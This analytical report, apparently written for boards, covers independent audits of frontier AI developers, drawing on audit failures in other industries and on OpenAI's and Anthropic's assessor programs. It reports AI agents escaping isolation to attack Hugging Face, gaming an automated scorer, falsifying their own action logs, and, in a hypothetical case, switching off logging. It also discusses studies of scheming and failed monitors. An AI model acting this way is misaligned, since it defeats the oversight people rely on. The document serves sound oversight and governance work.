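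Audits can also fail because the standard is too weak, as a food audit in Colorado did. In July 2011 an auditor gave Jensen Farms, a melon grower, 96 points out of 100 and a rating of "superior." Listeria from its cantaloupes killed 33 people that year. The auditor had recorded that the farm washed its melons without a disinfectant, but the scoring system did not treat this as a serious fault. An AI auditor who checks a developer only against the developer's own safety framework could make the same mistake.

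Food safety normally relies on more than one check. Brundage and colleagues describe how dairy farmers test raw milk, processing plants test it again on arrival, and regulators take random samples along the way. When all these checks fail, the whole industry can suffer. After a Chinese producer sold contaminated baby formula in 2008, thousands of babies went to hospital, and many Chinese parents still prefer foreign milk. A careful AI developer could likewise lose customers because of a careless rival.

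The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) deceived its auditor, TÜV Rheinland, a German firm authorized to certify medical devices under European rules. For years PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel, while TÜV repeatedly approved its quality system. TÜV's inspectors announced their visits, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. French regulators uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP's implants.

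TÜV had examined the company's procedures and paperwork but had not tested the implants. The EU's highest court confirmed in 2017 that European law did not generally require it to test them or make surprise visits. An independent laboratory test of a few implants taken from a hospital shelf could have exposed the fraud.

European rules now require unannounced inspections of medical device makers at least once every five years. For an AI developer, the public version of a model is the equivalent of a device on a hospital shelf. An auditor can buy access to it through an ordinary customer account and compare its answers with those of the version the developer supplied for testing.

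### What carries over to frontier AI

When an AI developer picks and pays its auditor, the auditor has almost the same conflict of interest as the auditors of textile plants in Gujarat did. The conflict may do more damage in AI, because there is no agreed way to measure the risk and so more is left to the auditor's judgment. The remedies are harder to copy because they relied on conditions that AI mostly lacks.

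| Condition | Pollution audits in Gujarat | Financial audits | Frontier AI audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard | A numerical limit for each pollutant | Detailed accounting and auditing rules | Each developer sets its own thresholds |
| Many similar companies | 473 plants, mostly textile factories | Thousands of listed companies | A handful of leading developers |
| Repeated measurement | Colleges repeated 20% of readings | Yearly audits, some of which inspectors review | Mostly single tests before a release |
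| Visible outcome | Anyone with the equipment can measure pollution | Missing money tends to come to light eventually | Some incidents are visible, but the worst harms may never occur |
| Outside penalty | The regulator can cut off a plant's power | Regulators, courts and investors can act | Limited and mostly new |

Plants in Gujarat had an agreed limit for soot and dust, so a college could show that an auditor's reading was wrong. In AI, developers disagree about what counts as a dangerous ability, and many never state exactly what result would make a model fail. Brundage and colleagues add that small differences in how testers run an evaluation can change its result substantially. If two AI testers disagree, both may be honest, and a bonus for accuracy would be unworkable because nobody knows the accurate answer.

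Some questions in an AI audit have a right answer, such as whether a required test took place before release. A board could have a second firm repeat a sample of these checks without waiting for the industry to agree on how to measure danger.

UL, the American product-testing organization, and similar bodies built their standards over many decades, and UL's safety mark now appears on 22 billion products a year. AI standards will have to mature much faster.

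The researchers in Gujarat could learn from averages because they had hundreds of comparable plants. Nobody could run the same experiment on the six signatories of the White House Accord, which include a chip maker and a social media company. If one of them had fewer incidents after commissioning an audit, the audit might have helped, or the company might have been lucky.

The shortage of auditors is just as big an obstacle to random assignment. In its first year, the experiment used 18 audit firms that could all do the same work, while 24 others worked only under the old terms. Brundage and colleagues name only a few private evaluators of frontier AI, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and these specialize in different risks. It would make little sense to assign a biosecurity firm to study whether a model deceives its users.

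A small market could help because, as Duflo and colleagues note, auditors have more reason to protect their reputations in a concentrated market, where clients and the public know who they are. But they add that even very concentrated markets in the United States have failed to keep reporting reliable without regulatory oversight. A few large firms dominate financial auditing, for example, and Andersen was one of them.

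The colleges usually returned to a plant to repeat the measurements within a couple of weeks, when conditions were still much the same. AI models can change faster than that. Brundage and colleagues describe developers updating a model mid-evaluation, which made the earlier results useless, and changing its settings without warning the testers. Outside evaluators also have far less computing power and fewer staff than the developer's own safety teams.

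In one respect, though, AI is easier to check than wastewater. A developer can save an exact copy of a model, and a second tester can ask it the same questions a year later, whereas nobody can retest wastewater that has already flowed into a river. The auditor's contract can require the developer to keep the tested version, its settings and the full record of results so that someone can repeat the work.

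Duflo and colleagues could show that audits reduced pollution because they measured the pollution directly. Nobody can observe a biological attack that did not happen, so a year without one is weak evidence that a developer's audit worked. Smaller failures provide better evidence. High-risk industries such as aviation treat near misses as early warnings, and AI has had several, including the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. After a near miss, a board can ask whether an earlier audit had examined the safeguard that failed and whether the auditor had reported a weakness. This would test the auditor as well as the company.

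**Outside penalties.** The regulator's role may be the hardest part of the Gujarat result to reproduce elsewhere. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities at about one in ten of the plants, so managers had good reason to fear an honest report. The Accord carries no such penalty. Even a powerful regulator can delegate too much, as Boeing's did when it left much of the 737 MAX's certification to the company.

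A safety committee with the power to halt a launch could play the regulator's role inside a company. Managers planning the launch would have to find the threat of a halt as credible as a factory in Surat found the threat of having its electricity cut off.

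## What makes an audit more than a formality?

An audit can change what a company does only if the auditor is free to look for problems and someone with power over the release must respond to them. Nine conditions make this possible, ranging from who picks the auditor to what happens when a finding is still open on launch day. OpenAI's embedded assessors meet several of them, but OpenAI's managers still control much of what the assessors see. Anthropic's choice of Accenture raises more doubt about conflicts of interest.

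### Choosing the auditor

The safety committee should choose the auditor and approve the fee. If managers do both, the auditor's next contract depends on the people it criticizes, as it did for the pollution auditors in Gujarat. Working for free only partly solves this. The research lab Transluce is taking no payment for its assessment of OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and OpenAI covers only computing, devices and workspace. But the two plan a larger assessment in early 2027 and have not settled the details, so Transluce could still lose that work if OpenAI dislikes its first report.

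Managers can also influence who does the audit by rejecting individuals. Every Transluce employee who works on site needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible grounds, but a committee can discourage misuse of the veto by asking for a written reason each time managers reject someone.

The auditor also needs a contact inside the company who is not one of the managers being audited. For internal audit, Gomez and colleagues favor having a chief audit executive on staff who brings in outside specialists. The executive can read the most sensitive material, while the specialists see only what their task requires. Because the executive reports to the board, he or she could also be the external auditor's day-to-day contact.

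An honest auditor without the right skills can give a dangerous model a clean report. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of hacking exercises that may measure a talent for puzzles rather than the ability to attack real systems. An assessor has to understand both hacking and test design to notice this. The team also needs enough people and time. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The researchers acknowledged in their report that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." A committee can have an independent expert read the audit plan before it signs.

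The committee should also ask about the auditor's other interests. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. If the talks resumed, Goodfire's staff would be examining a company that could make them rich. Apollo Research has a milder conflict. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that it has worked with OpenAI on stress tests of training methods meant to stop models from scheming. It will now examine whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert human control. Disclosure is probably enough for Apollo, but the committee should insist on hearing about any takeover approach immediately and be ready to replace the assessor.

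### Setting the scope and opening the records

Managers who can't leave a risk out of the scope at the start may try to remove it during the audit. The auditor's contract should therefore let managers propose a reduction in scope but leave the decision to the safety committee, and the final report should mention every reduction.

The committee has to make several design choices to set an audit's scope. The table lists the options that Gomez and colleagues describe for internal audits, most of which apply equally to external ones.

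| Choice | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| What to cover | The model; the systems around it, such as logging and access controls; governance, such as who can override a safeguard | Covering all of them costs the most, but work on one can reveal a weakness in another |
| Who does the work | Employees, outsiders or a mixture | Employees reduce the risk of leaks but look less independent |
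| How often | Yearly, every three or six months, as the need arises, or continuously | Frequent audits stay up to date but take more of the engineers' time |
| What auditors see | Policies and organization charts; internal reports and designs; interviews and incident records; code, logs and model tests | Technical material gives the best evidence but increases the security risk |

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* considers six questions about these reviews, including what to disclose outside the company and how the findings should guide development and release. For each question, it sets out a "minimalist", a "more ambitious" and a "comprehensive" approach. A company could take the comprehensive approach to reviewers' access and the minimalist approach to what happens after the review, so a director who hears that a review was "comprehensive" should ask in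 which respects.

An auditor's conclusion about a safeguard can depend on what kind of access they have. Suppose a company claims that a filter blocked dangerous biology questions throughout a month of internal testing. The policy made the filter compulsory, and the design document explains how it should work. But an engineer mentions in an interview that colleagues switched it off for a weekend to fix a fault, and the logs show 300 unfiltered requests. An auditor who had read only the policy and the design document would have confirmed the company's claim.

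Managers control access to systems and engineers' time, so the committee needs the chief executive to order staff to cooperate. It also needs a list of the requests that managers refused. Transluce has a version of the second safeguard. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

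### From a finding to a decision

A report addressed to "the company" may reach only the managers who arranged the audit. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The contract should require that the full report go to the safety committee. The independent directors should also meet the auditor without managers present, because an auditor may hesitate to call a safeguard weak in front of the person who built it.

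If auditors have no right to publish, outsiders can't tell a clean audit from a censored one. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI the right to remove sensitive information from their summary and could not independently disclose what it removed. The terms have since improved. Transluce can tell the public if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo can do the same, and OpenAI may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable, according to the statement Mowshowitz quotes. The confidential information belongs to the company, so someone there has to approve its release. The committee should settle disputes, since managers can easily mistake embarrassing information for confidential information.

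Findings also need deadlines, or they can stay on a list of planned improvements for months. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using, but neither had verified the patches. The patches may well work, but until someone tests them, the directors are relying on management's word, which they hired an auditor to avoid. The committee can set the deadline and pay the auditor to test again. Desai points to a new assurance service for AI agents, partly run by the accountants' professional body AICPA, that repeats its tests every quarter.

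The last condition is that open findings are tied to the power to halt work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI presents this as an early guideline. It treats full safety cases, which are complete evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe, as an aspiration. A board could turn the guideline into a firm rule by treating the documentation as incomplete while a serious finding is open. Managers would then need the committee's votes to go ahead, whereas the committee usually has to find the votes to stop a launch that is already under way, with customers waiting and the marketing paid for.

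Only a body that can halt the work can make such a rule, so at companies other than OpenAI the full board would probably have to adopt it or give a committee the authority.

### Where researchers and developers disagree

Developers accept that outsiders are useful. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) credits them with validating safety claims and protecting against blind spots. The disagreement is about who decides how deeply outsiders examine a developer's work.

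The Frontier Model Forum describes three uses of outside assessors among its members. In *confirmation*, assessors check the developer's own work by repeating tests, reviewing the methods or following the argument from the evidence to the conclusion. In *robustness*, they apply their own methods. In *supplementation*, they provide expertise or extra labor. The Forum says supplementation is less about evaluating safety claims, so a board shouldn't count it as an audit. Developers choose the mix to suit the model and the risk, and outside work complements internal safety processes without replacing them. The Forum presents this as current practice, not as a standard.

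Many outside researchers want the assessor to decide what to examine. Mother Jones quotes METR as writing in October that independent experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have." TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo also asks for an employee's level of access, with all the relevant data, records and documents, so that an assessment would still work if the developer tried to hide something. The same article gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies whether models resist being switched off. A model may do well on such a test because it is safe or because the developer trained it to pass, and outsiders need the training data to find out which.

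Who should select the records for an audit depends mainly on whether the audit has to work even when the company is hiding something. An honest developer can save everyone time by selecting the relevant records, but a dishonest developer's selection would make the audit unreliable, and nobody could tell from the report. It is reasonable for the company to control *how* auditors view sensitive material, for example on a locked computer in its offices, while the auditors choose *which* material they view.

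### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the four engagements on 16 November 2026. The table combines OpenAI's account with the assessors' statements.

| Assessor | Task | Access and time | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert human control in training, tests or internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Six people for four months. Selected models and saved versions from training, relevant data and code, and staff whom OpenAI authorizes | Two reports. It can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
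| METR | Look for misaligned behavior that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed | One large training run. METR sets its own priorities within the run and can sample saved versions and monitoring records | Its findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December. A handful of models, including at least one internal model, with their raw reasoning; selected tests and safety documents | Its own report, with nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
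| Goodfire | Analyze the inner workings of models during training to find and repair faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings as the work progresses, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

In the Forum's terms, Transluce's work is mainly confirmation, while Apollo and METR are testing robustness. Goodfire's is closest to supplementation. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work, though he welcomes the help for OpenAI. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking that would require a compliance review or a fuller audit.

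On 12 September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

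That last rule is probably the most damaging. An employee seriously worried about a manager is unlikely to say so through a channel that alerts the company. OpenAI's staff have extra reason to be cautious because the company recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back." Korbak has a grievance, and Mother Jones' publisher has sued OpenAI, but the assessors' published terms support the basic complaint.

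OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and can ask OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That appears to be true, since Apollo can examine training runs together with the model's reasoning and the rewards it received, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data just because it is unfavorable. But none of this addresses the objection that Altman promised more.

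By 4 December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had publicly objected that OpenAI had confined the work to "one part of one model's training," according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite result. Directors and the public know about the dispute only because Apollo had negotiated the right to describe its working conditions, which is a good reason to include that right in every audit contract.

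Transluce reports at least partly to OpenAI's board. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can complain directly to the committee about access or other conditions. OpenAI lists oversight and dispute resolution among its protocols for all embedded assessments, so the other three assessors may have a similar arrangement. The committee should check each contract.

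### Anthropic's program

Anthropic was the first to pledge to bring in embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and Altman made his promise in response. Anthropic then hired Accenture. For most of the nine conditions, public information doesn't show whether the Accenture contract meets them.

Accenture, a large consulting firm, has plenty of experience examining how companies run their controls, but testing a frontier model for hidden faults is a different skill, and Anthropic would probably need a technical firm as well. The conflict of interest is more troubling, because Accenture could lose far more from damage to its joint business group with Anthropic than from doing a poor assessment. If Anthropic's directors want to keep the firm, they could limit it to auditing governance and controls that it didn't help design, and have a second firm repeat some of its checks.

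It is also unclear whether Accenture reports to Anthropic's board. The board's safety and risk committee is the obvious recipient.

Anthropic and the other participants in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) let METR see the raw reasoning of their most capable internal models. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which non-public details METR could disclose. A committee could ask for its company's private report without waiting for a new program.

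### A serious finding three days before release

An assessor testing a model that works as an agent on customers' computers might report, three days before the planned release, that the model switched off logging of its own actions in 9 of 40 long tasks. The launch manager might object that the test gave the model administrator rights, which no sensible customer would do, and he could be right.

In a weak arrangement, he is also the assessor's main contact. He replies that the finding is out of scope because the contract covers the model's answers and not its permissions. The assessor asks to speak to the engineer who built the logging system, but she isn't on the approved list and the request will take a week. On Thursday, management gives the safety committee a summary that describes the assessment as complete apart from "one open question of method". Nobody has lied, but the company releases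 the model on Friday without the directors ever having made a decision. In its public report six weeks later, the assessor mentions that it could not fully examine the logging.

In a strong arrangement, the contract requires any serious finding to reach the committee's chair the same day, in the assessor's own words, with management's reply attached. By Tuesday afternoon the engineer has told the assessor that several large customers do grant administrator rights. On Wednesday the two sides repeat the test with ordinary rights, after writing down what result would change their minds. This time the model switches the record off in 2 of 40 tasks.

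Management was therefore partly right, since the rate has fallen from 22.5% to 5%. But 40 tasks is a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 17%. Even 40 clean results would have been compatible with a rate of 7%. The assessor would need about 300 tasks without a failure to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1%, and there isn't time to run that many by Friday.

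On Thursday the committee hears from the assessor alone and then from management. Its standing rule bars release of the agent while a serious finding is unresolved, unless a majority votes to allow it. The directors approve the ordinary chat version for release on Friday and hold the agent back for two weeks. The head of infrastructure has to move the record to where the model can't access it, and the assessor will then run 300 tasks on the repaired version.

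If the finding had been a false alarm, the weak arrangement would have produced the better result, because the company would have launched on time. But its directors would have had no way of knowing the alarm was false. Desai makes the related point that repairs can go wrong if the assessment doesn't record the original risk accurately. Under the weak arrangement, engineers would later have worked from a record that described the risk as a "question of method".

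Resolving a dispute under a real contract may not be this fast. Under Transluce's terms, a disagreement goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI and then to executives and the committee. The terms mention disputes about access, redactions and other conditions, but do not clearly cover a disputed finding just before a launch. A committee could add that case to the contract and set the time limits in hours.

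### The case against strict independence

The Frontier Model Forum notes that few organizations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. If a board ruled out everyone who had ever worked with the company, it might lose Apollo and METR and end up with a firm that had no ties to the company but didn't know what to look for. To avoid this, a board can accept past joint research if the auditor discloses it, but it should refuse an auditor that designed the safeguards under review or hopes to sell the company something larger than the audit.

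**Closeness to engineers.** Auditors who have little contact with engineers may misunderstand what they are testing. According to the Forum, a review of test methods is most useful early, while developers can still change the tests, and a review of the whole safety argument works best when reviewers and developers can discuss it repeatedly. METR and Redwood had access to OpenAI's code and some of its technical staff when they found the vulnerabilities. This is a strong argument for auditors to work closely with engineers, but not for giving engineers a say in the conclusions. An auditor can explain exactly how a safeguard failed and leave the design of the repair to others, so that it never has to assess its own work.

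**Security.** AI companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, Reuters reported in October. Deeper access also gives a careless or dishonest assessor more chances to tamper with a model or steal its weights. OpenAI's summer pilot shows that a company can limit these risks without hiding the evidence. The two researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI's own devices, which never left the premises. Gomez and colleagues suggest further measures, such as clean rooms and access that expires after a set time. Technology can also help protect evaluators' secrets. Google DeepMind researchers have described a form of testing in which Google can't see the evaluator's questions, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Security is a much weaker reason to stop auditors from looking at material than to stop them from copying it, and managers who refuse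 access on this ground should have to explain the refusal to the committee.

The hardest objection to answer is that most directors could not tell whether a test with administrator rights was realistic, and might believe whichever side sounded more confident, the auditor or management. Always siding with management would waste the auditor's fee, while always siding with the auditor would hand control of the company's releases to a firm that bears none of the cost of a delay.

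Directors can keep a technical adviser who works for neither side, and they don't have to settle the technical question themselves. In the imagined case, the committee only had to see that it was still uncertain how often the model would switch off its records in normal use, that one product depended on the answer and the other did not, and that two more weeks would probably provide it. Directors regularly make that kind of judgment about lawsuits, factories and acquisitions. The decision would be harder if the experts still disagreed after the two weeks, so the committee should agree beforehand how long it will wait.

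## What have audits of AI developers found and changed so far?

Outside reviews of AI developers have found faults, and developers have fixed some of them. There is no evidence yet on whether these reviews prevent accidents. Each review covered a single incident, document, test method or set of safeguards, so none was an audit of a whole developer as AVERI defines it. The table shows what is publicly known about five of these reviews.

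| Case | What outsiders could see | What they added | What changed | Is the board known to have seen it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face (2026) | About 1,300 full transcripts, over six days on site | The scale of the attack, and agents' tampering with their own records | A long repair plan, but how much of it came from the outsiders is unclear | A board committee oversaw OpenAI's own review. Whether it read the outsiders' report is not known |
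| OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss (2025) | A draft paper, training details and test transcripts | Gaps in the tests, and no clear threshold for danger | OpenAI adopted about half of 17 recommendations | No. An internal advisory group received them |
| Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | The unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions | Weak evidence behind several claims | Anthropic revised the report | Not known |
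| Anthropic's report on automated research (2026) | A non-public supplement | A misreported staff survey | METR expected a correction | Not known |
| UK government tests of safeguards (2025) | Prototype safeguards and models without some of their protections | Ways past the safeguards | Fixes, and one major redesign | Not known |

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release. It ran both as agents, which use software tools and can work alone for days, on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Some agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face.

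*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three investigators learned inside OpenAI afterwards. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist, so the report is a joint account by the two organizations. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

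They found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that only one or two agents were previously thought to be involved.

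The agents mostly tried to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the permitted way. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved in OpenAI's own tests, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

Agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, which is the most important finding for future audits. The investigators described the cases they saw as small, obvious experiments and found no sign that agents had managed to rewrite earlier entries. But an auditor who relies on a model's activity logs now has to consider whether the model could have changed them.

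### Why six days were better than two

The investigators originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and soon received about 200 more. On 3 August they offered OpenAI a choice between supplying broader data and publishing sooner with the gaps clearly described. OpenAI chose to publish sooner because collecting the data would take a long time.

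After a second visit, the investigators warned in a revised draft that they might be missing important events. OpenAI then checked and found that the investigators' transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It used a simple search, which the investigators could verify, to gather about 1,200 transcripts, including some they already had. The final set covered just over 90% of the activity on the message board during the attack. The investigators discovered only then that agents had falsified records.

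An audit that ended after two days would have missed this. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back twice, but the data improved because the investigators had measured how much was missing and could publish the result. A safety committee could require the same measurement whenever managers choose which evidence an auditor sees, and could budget for a return visit.

The investigators could not question the research model that led the attack. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the records for them. Some of the attackers ran on the same model, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them. They reply that people could not have read so much material in the time available. That is surely true, but a second team using a different company's model could have checked a sample.

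### What OpenAI's own report added

OpenAI published a technical report on the same day. It contains the information a director would probably find most worrying, which is how often staff had seen signs of trouble:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about agents' activity. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that they did not need to stop the run.
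- On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. They took it offline and closed the known gaps, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp the importance of the agents' messages.
- Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported on the missed warnings. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

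The outsiders did not examine any of this. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of its safeguards, its investigation and its planned repairs. It also excluded events before 26 June and after 13 July, including the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own cloud systems. The outsiders investigated what the agents did, but the only account of what managers did comes from the company. A board in the same position should also commission someone to investigate the managers' actions, because managers have the most to lose from the findings.

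OpenAI has promised tighter limits on network access, automatic monitoring of models' reasoning, and clearer rules on who can stop an experiment. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI says the outsiders' assessment informed its analysis but doesn't attribute any particular fix to them.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. METR and Redwood had found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring of agents in a separate pilot that summer, so a director has good reason to want the claim about monitoring tested.

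OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the company's review. This is the only one of the five cases in which directors had a publicly known role. The technical report describes the committee's general duties but not what it read or decided.

### Seventeen recommendations for gpt-oss

The gpt-oss case gives the clearest count of how much advice a developer accepted and how much it rejected. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain. Because OpenAI could not recall the model after release, it tried beforehand to make a dangerous version itself. Its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then tested whether it reached the "High" danger level in the company's safety framework.

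METR (2025) reviewed this method while OpenAI could still change it. OpenAI had tried it on an earlier model, and METR commented on the draft paper and the results. Its recommendations went to OpenAI's researchers and internal Safety Advisory Group.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Adopted, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways to draw out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
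| Requests for other information | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of the six recommendations marked as urgent but only three of the other 11, for a total of eight. OpenAI counted nine, and may have included one that METR classed as only partly addressed.

Some of the changes were substantial. OpenAI added training material in which a model had to find deliberate errors in biology procedures, because METR pointed out that this skill could decide whether a model counted as "High". Researchers also fixed a biology test whose earlier version had overstated models' scores, and reran it on all the models. The new results made the models look less dangerous.

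The adoption rate probably makes OpenAI look more receptive to advice than it was. OpenAI had told reviewers to suggest only what it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain, which ruled out more demanding recommendations that it would have been less likely to accept. METR also had no mandate to judge whether OpenAI should release the model.

OpenAI did not fully adopt one urgent recommendation, which was to state clearly what would make a model "High". It first replied that it made a holistic judgment. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Without the thresholds, outsiders could improve the test but not check whether the model had passed it.

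OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss has an appendix listing the recommendations the company adopted and those it did not. Every safety committee could copy this practice. Directors who receive such a list, with a reason for each refusal, can ask about the refusals without reading the whole audit.

### Three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed three of Anthropic's reports on risks from its models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the chance that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1, acting on its own, would contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by corrupting safety research. Anthropic largely agreed with METR's review and with another by an internal team, and listed some possible improvements in an appendix. It published its report without settling the remaining disagreements because it considered the subject too timely to wait.

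The next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, made the same kind of argument. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and could tell readers that these passages had little influence on its conclusions. Outside review has a modest benefit here, since readers would otherwise have only the company's word that it has not hidden anything important.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rates 15 of the company's claims. METR agreed with ten, mostly agreed with four and was uncertain about one, but it found significant problems in the reasoning behind seven. It accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

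METR had two main objections. Anthropic's tests for hidden goals might mean little if the model could tell it was being tested. The evidence that Opus 4.6 lacked dangerous abilities also rested mainly on a small survey of employees, and METR doubted the survey would reliably catch new dangerous abilities.

Anthropic also told METR privately that its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

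METR (2026) published separate reviews of the report it first received and of a revised version, so readers could compare the two. It said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A board deciding whether to release a model doesn't have that evidence, so it should not assume that an auditor who is confident after launch would have been as confident before it.

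### The survey of 16 employees

The third review came after Anthropic adopted its current safety policy and covers the "Risk Report: February 2026". In one section of the report, Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 could not automate scientific research to a dangerous degree. Anthropic's automated tests could no longer rule this out because the model did so well on most of them. The company relied instead on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher.

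Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

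The survey's design was a bigger problem than the missing answer. The most reassuring option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could push results in one direction, though METR saw no sign that the company had put strong pressure on them.

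METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately show this. METR based its conclusion partly on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a risky field. It recommended better early indicators of AI progress and a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%. Anthropic is not known to have published a list of which recommendations it adopted, although OpenAI published one for gpt-oss.

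A director who read only METR's conclusion would have learned that the auditor agreed with management, but would have missed the more useful finding that management had reached a probably correct answer by a method that could easily produce a wrong one next time. A committee should therefore ask an auditor for separate opinions on the evidence and the risk.

METR describes exchanges with Anthropic's staff but does not mention the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to approve such reviewers. It is therefore unclear whether either had a role in this review or received it.

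### Government tests of safeguards

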